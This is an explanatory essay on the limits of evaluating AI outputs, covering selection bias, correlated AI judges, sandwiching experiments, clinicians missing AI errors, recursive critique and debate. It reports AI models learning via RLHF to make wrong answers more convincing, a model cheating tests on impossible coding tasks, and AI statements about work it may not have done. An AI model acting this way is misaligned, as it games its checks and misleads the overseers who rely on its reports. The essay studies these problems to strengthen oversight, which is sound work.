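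An evaluator's calibration can carry over from cases with known answers to cases without them. A doctor who is calibrated on thousands of patients is probably fairly well calibrated on the patient who moves away and is never heard from again. If the outputs without answers differ visibly from the others, for instance by being longer, we can check how the evaluator did on long outputs and adjust. This works if the record contains enough cases of each kind and includes whatever determines which outputs get answers. It fails for a kind of output that never gets an answer. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training AI on easy tasks in the hope that it will do well on hard ones: nobody can directly measure how well ability carries over to a task they cannot evaluate. In the example above, we could not tell from the 600 known cases whether the other 400 are right 90% of the time or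 70%.

### The top-rated output is probably overrated

AI outputs usually go through some selection before people use them. A system may generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest rating, and training on human feedback pushes a model towards whatever raters approve of. Ratings reflect error as well as quality, so choosing the highest rating favours overrated outputs as well as good ones. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that even when estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated.

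Bidders at auctions have the same problem, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose each output's true quality is drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its rating is that quality plus an independent error from the same distribution. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the top rating out of 100 averages 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average half of that top rating, about 1.8, is quality and the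 other half is error.

| Outputs to choose from | Average top rating | Average quality of the top-rated output | Average quality of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for how much the rating overstates the winner's quality: (1 − h²) × σ × κ. In this formula, h² is the share of the ratings' variance that comes from real differences in quality, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and κ is the average maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. Here the overstatement is 0.5 × 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 1.8. It grows with the number of candidates because κ does.

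The standard repair is to shrink each rating towards the average. *SAGE* (2026) uses the factor

b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true quality and s that of the rating error. In the example b is 1/2, and an evaluator who halves every rating is calibrated again, even about the winner. But this evaluator has to know s. The ratings themselves show only the total variance, which is 2. Someone who believes that the error variance is 0.25 will attribute the other 1.75 to quality, multiply by 0.875 and expect the winner to have a quality of 3.1 when the true average is 1.8.

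Rating the same outputs twice measures only the part of the error that changes from one rating to the next. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge assessed 2,160 attempts by AI agents at customer-service tasks. When run again, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. Yet it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 48.8% to 68.3% of attempts, depending on the agent and the type of task, so at least one of the two must often have been wrong. Anyone who estimated the judge's error from its repeated verdicts would find hardly any, and so would shrink its ratings very little. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that such corrections are sensitive to starting assumptions, arguably most of all when the same data were used to pick the winner. Their method reduces this sensitivity.

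Another good fix is to have a second reviewer rate the winner. If the second reviewer's error is independent of the first's, the new rating will average 1.8, which is correct. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it will average about 2.7, because the second reviewer shares part of the first one's mistake.

In this example a wider search keeps finding better outputs, but in real searches the outputs can get worse. *Decision System Engineering* mentions earlier research on picking the best of n outputs, in which the score used for picking kept rising as n grew, while the true score peaked and then fell. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with no random error. A model that is accurate and calibrated on past data recommends an option for which it predicts an outcome comparable to the best possible, but the true outcome is zero. Choosing the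 highest prediction picks out an option the model is badly wrong about, and because the data contain no noise, shrinking the predictions to correct for noise would not help.

Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar from training on human approval, which they call optimisation pressure. They argue that training removes the errors raters notice and leaves those they miss. If so, a catch rate measured on an earlier system will overstate the rate on the current one. They do not measure this effect, and they accept that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

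The top-rated output can be the right choice even if its rating is far too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) observes that a decision-maker who wants to minimise regret cares only about the true outcomes, not the estimates, and has nothing to regret after picking the best option. The top-rated of 100 outputs has an expected quality of 1.8, compared with 0 for a random one. This is enough to justify the choice when someone just needs to pick one output, such as a slogan, but not when they must decide whether an output is good enough to use at all. If safe use requires a quality of 2.5, an output rated 3.5 has only about a one in seven chance of meeting the standard.

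### Ten reviewers can be worth two

Asking several people is the usual remedy for one person's mistakes, and it works to the extent that they don't all make the same ones. Suppose n reviewers each give an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors of n reviewers were independent, each with variance σ², the variance of their average would be σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the n reviewers are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent reviewers. A thousand would be equivalent to just under 2, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent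 Sources*, made the general point that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to AI judges. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%.

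The effect on confidence is worse than the effect on accuracy. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs but were wrong on 9.1% of those, so even unanimous agreement didn't justify near-certainty. If their errors had been independent, the error rate on those pairs would have been about 0.02%.

The same thing can happen when people combine pieces of evidence instead of votes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a safety assessment that cites ten research papers, each of which suggests that the next AI system isn't scheming. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of missing scheming when it is present. If the misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But perhaps all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make them all miss. The probability that all ten miss is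 then at least 10%, even though the 30% figure is correct for each paper. AI agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to produce papers with shared assumptions like this. Relying on a few key papers makes the calculation easier but requires trusting whoever picked them.

People could still be calibrated if they knew the correlations. A supervisor who had Kohli's results could say "91%" whenever the nine judges agreed, and would be calibrated on sentence pairs of that kind. Kohli could find that number only because 100 people had labelled each pair. Nobody has a set of labelled cases for the safety papers, and there may be shared assumptions that nobody has thought to write down.

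The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a more diverse panel lowers the correlation between judges' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still did better than any single judge. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and a panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Among the cleverer ways of weighting the votes, those that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

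Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) included judges from the GPT-6 generation, which had to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. The judges fell into two groups, one that tended to blame an early step and one that tended to blame a late step or find no mistake. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that the group is right.

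People may differ from one another more usefully than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same tasks. But the estimate treats the majority's answer as ground truth, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. If people share many such mistakes, the true figure is lower. Diversity is still useful, especially when evaluators use different methods and not just different models, but someone has to measure whether their errors differ.

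### Certifying an evaluator takes a better one

To certify that an evaluator is calibrated, we have to compare their verdicts with the right answers. If no fact or outcome supplies those answers, another evaluator must. Every mistake the second evaluator makes then either counts against the first or hides a mistake they both made. So the second evaluator has to be better than the first, at least on these outputs, and we need a reason to believe they are. Mahran describes the resulting regress, in which certifying one evaluator's limits takes a sharper evaluator, who faces the same problem.

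The results can be badly wrong if the better evaluator is missing. Suppose an AI judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers to mark two stronger models. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so model A matches the judge on the 80 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong, and scores 95%. Model B matches the judge on 80 + 5 questions and scores 85%, ten points lower than model A, even though it answered ten more questions correctly.

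*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when the models improve strictly on the judge in this way. Real models don't fit this condition exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, to mark the ten best models on that test, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. They also show that a judge can agree with the ground truth at a high rate and still be very biased. Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points, so without further assumptions a judge would need more than 99% agreement with the ground truth on every model to rank them reliably.

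Correcting a judge's biases raises the same difficulty, because we can't tell whether a preference is a bias without knowing what an accurate judge would favour. For example, AI judges often favour long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on a set of machine-written summaries that people had scored for quality. People had also tended to score longer summaries higher, and the correction made the judge worse at picking out the best ones.

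Some checks on an evaluator don't require knowing the right answers. If an evaluator gives an output a 90% chance of being correct when it is worded one way and 60% when it is worded another, at least one of those numbers is off. But a perfectly consistent evaluator can still always be wrong in the same direction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering any question about a judge itself requires either correct labels or varied wordings. It used correct labels to show that a judge marking answers against a checklist was lenient, which nobody could have discovered from the judge's verdicts alone. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing elements and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

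The regress often stops, because a proof checker such as Lean or a patient's recovery can settle a question without anybody's judgement. An examiner also doesn't have to be a better judge than the person they examine, as long as they know the answers. A mediocre programmer can change one line of a program so that it fails, and then see whether an expert finds the fault. Debate between AI systems is another attempt to let a weaker judge supervise stronger ones. But a person can plant only the errors they can think of, and finding them all doesn't show that an expert would catch errors nobody has thought of. To test for those, the examiner would have to notice something the expert misses.

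### What outcomes, audits and stable conditions can repair

Many answers eventually arrive, and Foster and Hart's method of correcting forecasts by past frequencies can then use them, but the AI may have changed in the meantime. If answers take two years and the developer releases a new version every six months, the first answers about one version arrive when people are using the fourth version after it. Suppose 80% of the outputs that a reviewer called "very likely sound" were sound in the old version. The corrected forecast for the current version is then 80%, whether the share of such outputs that are sound is now 60% or 95%. Foster and Hart's guarantee still holds, because it concerns the average over a long series of forecasts, but it doesn't cover the particular outputs that people have to judge this month. Delayed answers are much more useful if the AI, the tasks and the reviewers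 all change slowly compared with the delay.

A random audit directly addresses the problem of unrepresentative cases. The auditor picks outputs at random, including rejected ones, and finds the right answer to each, however much work that takes. If about 90% of an AI system's outputs are right, the auditor must check about 140 to estimate that share to within five percentage points (with 95% confidence). An AI judge can reduce this number by roughly checking many other outputs, but Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, it can at best halve the number of true answers required. In their experiments, the reduction was usually smaller.

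An audit also assumes that someone can find the right answer if you spend enough money. This is true of a legal citation, because someone can look up the case, but often not of a proposal in AI safety research. The researchers in the TASTE study agreed on which of two proposals was better barely more often than chance. Hiring more of them would give a more precise estimate of what such researchers think, but wouldn't necessarily show which proposals are good.

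An evaluator can become calibrated enough for most purposes when similar cases come up often, the answers arrive soon, and nobody is optimising the outputs to win the evaluator's approval. Weather forecasters work under roughly these conditions, and a team that checks AI translations of routine invoices might too. Slight miscalibration often doesn't change what people do. If an editor publishes any summary that is at least 80% likely to be accurate, and a reviewer puts the chance at 90% when it is really 87%, the editor will publish the summary either way.

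Small errors in an estimated probability matter far more when a single failure would do great harm. An evaluator who puts the chance that a system is safe at 99.99% when it is 99.9% is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point but understates the risk tenfold. To confirm by random audit that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would have to check about 30,000 cases and find no failures.

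## Experiments on people judging AI that knows more than they do

To measure how well people judge an AI that knows more than they do, researchers need someone who knows even more to check the answers. In 2021, Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which places the model between two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it, and experts, who know more, mark the results. The non-experts are in the position everyone may be in with future systems, except that experts can still check how well they did.

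### The 2022 experiment and its reanalysis

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, using questions with known answers instead of experts. Participants could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model but could not search the web. With the model's help, people's scores on the exam questions rose from 57% to 75%, above the 66% that the model reached alone with the best prompting method. In the other task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, too long to read in that time. People alone scored 49%, the model alone at most 67%, and the two together 77%.

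The participants attributed the gain to how they questioned the model. Some asked for separate facts before asking for an answer. Others turned each option into a true-or-false question and asked each one in a new conversation to expose contradictions. Neither method requires much knowledge of the subject, so if they explain the gain, people might be able to use them on far more capable models.

Bowman and colleagues did not think their result justified relying on chat to oversee such models. They had left out the best of the five participants on each task, whose unaided scores of 84% and 89% showed more knowledge or skill than the design allowed. This also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers often won't, although the participants' accuracy rose by less than one percentage point between the first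 and second halves of the work. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found little sign that questioning the model had produced the gain on the exam questions. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they asked it nothing. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning was useless. But participants could have achieved part of the gain just by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest.

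Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right, for a total of 55. The model gets 28 of the 40 and 35 of the 60 right, for a total of 63. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, they get 75, close to the real result, without assessing any of the model's arguments. Now suppose a better model gets all 40 and 54 of the 60 right. It scores 94 alone, and the person using the same strategy also scores 94, because they can't answer the six questions the model gets wrong and so copy its errors. The strategy beats the model alone only if the person knows some answers that the model gets wrong.

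It can't explain the gain on the story questions, because participants had no time to read the story and so rarely knew the answers. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions. Participants reported asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking it up in the story. This is a real check that would also work with a better model, but only because participants had the story.

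### When people have little knowledge to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on subjects that few participants knew: surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two options, such as two Lojban translations of the same English sentence.

In the first experiment, 192 online workers answered four questions each, before and after chatting with a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's direct answers. The half of participants who first read arguments the model had written for both answer options scored 73%, which was not significantly different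 from the model's 75%. The other half scored 69%.

Participants usually missed the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered that question correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. To reach 71% overall, participants must have been right on about 82% of the other questions. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the hit rate is 0.375, the false-alarm rate is about 0.18, and d′ is about 0.6.

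Even this gives the participants too much credit, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had supported the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Cross-examination therefore sometimes works, at least on a 2023 model that contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt it would work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

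The main experiment gave people more time, more money and access to the web. The 106 participants, all British freelancers, each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For every question they saw an answer and reasoning from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

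Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than simple copying. On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on wrong answers than on right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

The participants' explanations suggest why their research failed to correct them. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and took this to mean that the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have first adopted GPT-4's answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Confirmation bias would then explain why they became surer of the answer when they were supposed to be testing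 it.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was wrong on certain questions because most of what is written about them supports the wrong answer. Someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer might then read the same web pages and become confident in the same mistake.

Ten other people did the task without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, the same as the main groups, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. The main groups' scores bunched around 75%, as we would expect if most people mostly followed GPT-4. Seeing its answers may have helped people who were bad at research and held back those who were good at it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the group was small and not randomly assigned. A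 larger comparison on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong would show how much of the growing confidence came from seeing its answer.

### Errors that became harder to catch

Training a model on human approval can favour the errors that people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people judge a model's outputs from before and after such training, without knowing which were which. They used two open 7-billion-parameter models, now about three years old. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each solution to a programming problem and could run their own tests.

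| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. For the second reward, readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

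In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five. The programs also became harder to read, which made evaluators rely even more on tests. In the reading task, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

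Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argue that the training was unrealistic. In the reading task, it cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the story at all. The model could therefore rarely earn reward by being right, but could still earn it by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned very little, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In the programming task, the length limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

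Chandna and colleagues dispute why the outputs changed, not how people judged them, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from the model after it was trained. Wen's experiment is good evidence that a model's errors can become more convincing without its answers becoming more accurate, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect.

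### Doctors reading wrong advice

Medical trials test people who have relevant training, and several of them plant errors in the AI's advice so that researchers know where it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

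Physicians who received the flawed set named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76% of cases, compared with 90% in the other group. Their average score on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning was 73%, compared with 85%. Both gaps were probably about twice as large on the three cases with wrong advice. If the errors did not affect the three cases with sound advice, the whole 14-point gap in diagnoses came from the other three, where it must have been about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably larger still among those who read the wrong advice.

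The 29-point difference may reflect both harm from wrong advice and help from correct advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on every case. A physician who missed a diagnosis after reading a wrong suggestion might have missed it without AI too. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group without AI.

An earlier trial, from late 2023, did have such a group. HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy* reports that 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. If correct advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of their 29-point difference would be harm from wrong advice. But the two trials used different physicians, cases and models, so this is a weak basis for an estimate.

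Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* looked at errors in medical information from GPT-4o rather than wrong diagnoses. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports that junior clinicians in simulated encounters caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations (false statements the model had made up). The clinicians did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, and 13% of them caught none.

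A catch rate of 15.8% is alarming, but it doesn't show how well the clinicians could tell true statements from false ones unless we also know their false-alarm rate. If they objected to 1% of the true statements, their d′ (a measure of discrimination) was about 1.3, meaning they could tell the difference fairly well but rarely objected. If they objected to 10%, their d′ was about 0.3, and they could hardly tell the difference. Asking them to be stricter would catch many more hallucinations with a modest increase in false alarms in the first case, but would mostly produce more false alarms in the second.

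### Missing knowledge, deference or lack of effort?

Someone may accept a wrong output because they don't know enough to see the error, because they trust the AI over their own judgement, or because they don't look hard enough. The three causes can produce the same score, but they need different remedies. Paying people more may make them look harder, but it won't teach them a language such as Lojban. Language lessons won't help people who drop their own correct answer as soon as the AI disagrees.

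Lack of effort is the easiest cause to test, and the evidence for it is weak. Wen's readers used their full three minutes before and after the training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, yet made more mistakes. In the second wave of the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer and were explicitly allowed to research for longer than 20 minutes. Few took the extra time, and those without the list of research questions scored 74%, the same as in the first wave. The two waves differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay. Even readers who used all their time may have needed far more, since three minutes is not long to check an argument about a 5,000-word passage.

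It is harder to tell whether people miss an AI's errors because they lack knowledge or because they defer to it, partly because deferring can be sensible. A person who is right 55% of the time alone will usually score best by copying an AI that is right 75% of the time, but will then catch none of its errors. Since copying can raise overall accuracy, a researcher who wants to know whether people can oversee an AI needs their hit rate (how often they reject its wrong answers) and false-alarm rate (how often they reject its right ones) instead.

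The clearest sign of harmful deference is when someone answers correctly alone and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. That person either knew enough to be right or guessed well. Comparing these participants with people who reconsider without seeing the AI's answer would show how often correct answers change anyway. But committing to a first answer may make people more willing to disagree with the AI afterwards. Experiments can avoid this by asking only some participants, chosen at random, for a first answer.

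| What researchers change, keeping the AI outputs the same | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Whether the judges are experts or beginners | Missing knowledge |
| Whether judges see the AI's answer or only the question | Deference |
| Whether the label names an AI or a student as the author | Deference |
| How much time and pay judges receive | Lack of effort |

Comparisons between experts and beginners are imperfect because experts may also be more used to disagreeing with advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research on skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that compares how AI explanations affect clinicians and lay people. Any difference between those groups could come from knowledge, confidence or both. Teaching a random half of the lay people the relevant facts first would help, because the two halves would then differ only in what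 they had learned.

Researchers could also vary the kind of error. Ashoo distinguishes checking that a cited source exists and contains the claim, checking that the AI has interpreted it correctly, and checking that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits the patient. Anyone willing to follow a link can do the first check, but the other two require medical knowledge. A lack of medical knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation if clinicians miss invented citations, but a likely one if they catch those and still miss studies the AI has misinterpreted.

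*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating deference. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training each judged six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Random assignment makes it unlikely that they knew more medicine, so a warning seems to have helped them use what they knew. But the traffic light also gave them new information, and some may have deferred to it instead of to ChatGPT. A third group that saw only the benchmark accuracy would help separate these explanations.

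Sometimes people can't judge an AI's work because they lack information, however much they know. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 pairs of AI sessions and judged from the text alone whether the AI had followed instructions about how to work. They agreed with each other barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.13), and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 responses that had complied. An AI's statement that it checked every file can read the same whether or not it did so. More expertise, suspicion or effort would do little to help someone who can see only that statement, but they could check it against a log of the files the AI opened.

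### Newer models and more senior judges

These experiments do not test how well senior experts catch the natural mistakes that frontier models make in late 2026. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 used the newest model, but the researchers had planted its errors. The late-2023 trial included 26 fully trained attending physicians, but it measured whether a model improved their diagnoses, not whether they noticed its errors. A senior expert should catch some errors that a beginner misses. However, a newer model may leave fewer of the contradictions that helped participants catch GPT-3.5's errors, and a longer record of being right gives even an expert more reason to trust it.

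Such a study would take a lot of expert time, because good models make few errors. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 12 of the 48 answers each participant saw were wrong. If a newer model were wrong on only 2% of questions in an expert's field, the expert would have to review about 600 answers to see 12 errors, which would take 200 hours at 20 minutes each. Researchers could save time by choosing a sample with a higher proportion of the model's mistakes, but experts who kept finding mistakes would probably become more suspicious than they are at work.

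## Whether AI assistance can keep human judgement useful

People who cannot find an AI system's errors alone may be able to find them with help from AI. A second model can flag possible mistakes, generate counterarguments or split a large task into parts that a person can check. In each case, the person answers a different question instead of judging directly whether the output is right. This helps only if the person can answer that question and the answer shows whether the output is right.

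### Judging an objection instead of an answer

A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an output. If an AI writes a 300-line program, an unaided reviewer has to search every line for mistakes. If a critic model reports that line 212 divides by the number of customers, which can be zero, the reviewer only has to read that line and check whether the number can be zero. Confirming a flaw usually takes less skill than finding it. But the reviewer may waste time on flaws the critic invented, and gets no help with flaws it missed.

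In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people without them, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recount in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). The tasks were fairly simple, so people could probably recognise most flaws once a critique had pointed them out.

On harder work, a critic may be right that a solution is flawed but wrong about why. A test that scores only the verdict will not reveal this, so researchers need solutions whose flaws experts have already located. *FindTheFlaws* is a collection of about 2,600 solutions and arguments, in subjects from surgery to programming, many with an expert's note on the error. Its 2026 version tested models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. On difficult medical exam questions, the best model named the right flaw in 80% of the flawed solutions, and a single clinician did so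 in 34%. Arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons were much harder to judge. A programmer who trusts such an argument will correctly reject the program but then repair the wrong part of it. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments and human experts in 26%, perhaps partly because experts disagree about what the flaw is.

### Critiques of critiques

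If a critique is itself too hard to judge, an AI can write a critique of the critique, and so on. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that each level is easier to judge than the one below. At the first level, a critic reads two answers to a question, with their reasoning, and gives a verdict on the right answer. At the second level, another critic reads two of these critiques and gives a verdict, and at the third level a critic reads two second-level critiques. The person at the top only has to decide which of two assessments makes more sense, instead of solving the problem.

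The method looked promising when people did all the work. Thirty-two annotators with bachelor's degrees answered 66% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly, and were right 83% of the time as first-level critics, 91% at the second level and 94% at the third. Part of this gain comes from having more people work on each question. When first-level critics took a majority vote, using about as much total effort as one second-level verdict, they reached 87%, so the second level added four points rather than eight. On an English reading test, the second level added almost nothing (60.9% against 60.8%).

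One way to oversee AI is to have the model write the answers and the critiques, while a person gives only the final verdict. Wen, Lou and colleagues tried this with two Qwen2.5 models from 2024, on questions that the models answered better than the annotators did.

| Questions and model | Person answers alone | Person judges the AI's answers | Person judges the AI's critiques | Person judges the AI's critiques of critiques |
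|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In three of the four settings, people did worse at the last level than at the one before. The drops were only one to three questions out of 64, so they may be due to chance, but these results show no sign that adding levels keeps helping. People's own contribution also seems to have shrunk. They were about five points more accurate on average than the material they were shown when they judged the AI's answers or its critiques, but only about two points more accurate when they judged critiques of critiques.

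The choice of questions probably made the method look more effective than it is. Wen, Lou and colleagues left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. If a model always makes the same mistake, its critiques will probably repeat it, and the person making the final judgement will see two assessments that agree on the wrong answer.

Another version of the experiment used a model as the final judge. A judge weaker than the model it supervised generally did better with higher-level critiques, but a stronger judge did better looking at the answers directly, perhaps because the weaker model's critiques misled it.

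### Letting two models argue

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in the hope that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. A dishonest debater has to keep a false story consistent, and an honest opponent needs to find only one hole in it. The judge has to recognise which argument has failed, but doesn't have to know the answer.

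Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judge claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with the single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser was persuasive on either side, talking people out of a wrong answer in 75% of the sessions where it could and out of a right answer in 51%.

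Debate also gave a better Brier score, 0.231 against 0.335, although people remained overconfident. If their confidence ratings count as probabilities, even the better score is poor, because someone who was right 70.1% of the time and always said "70%" would score 0.21.

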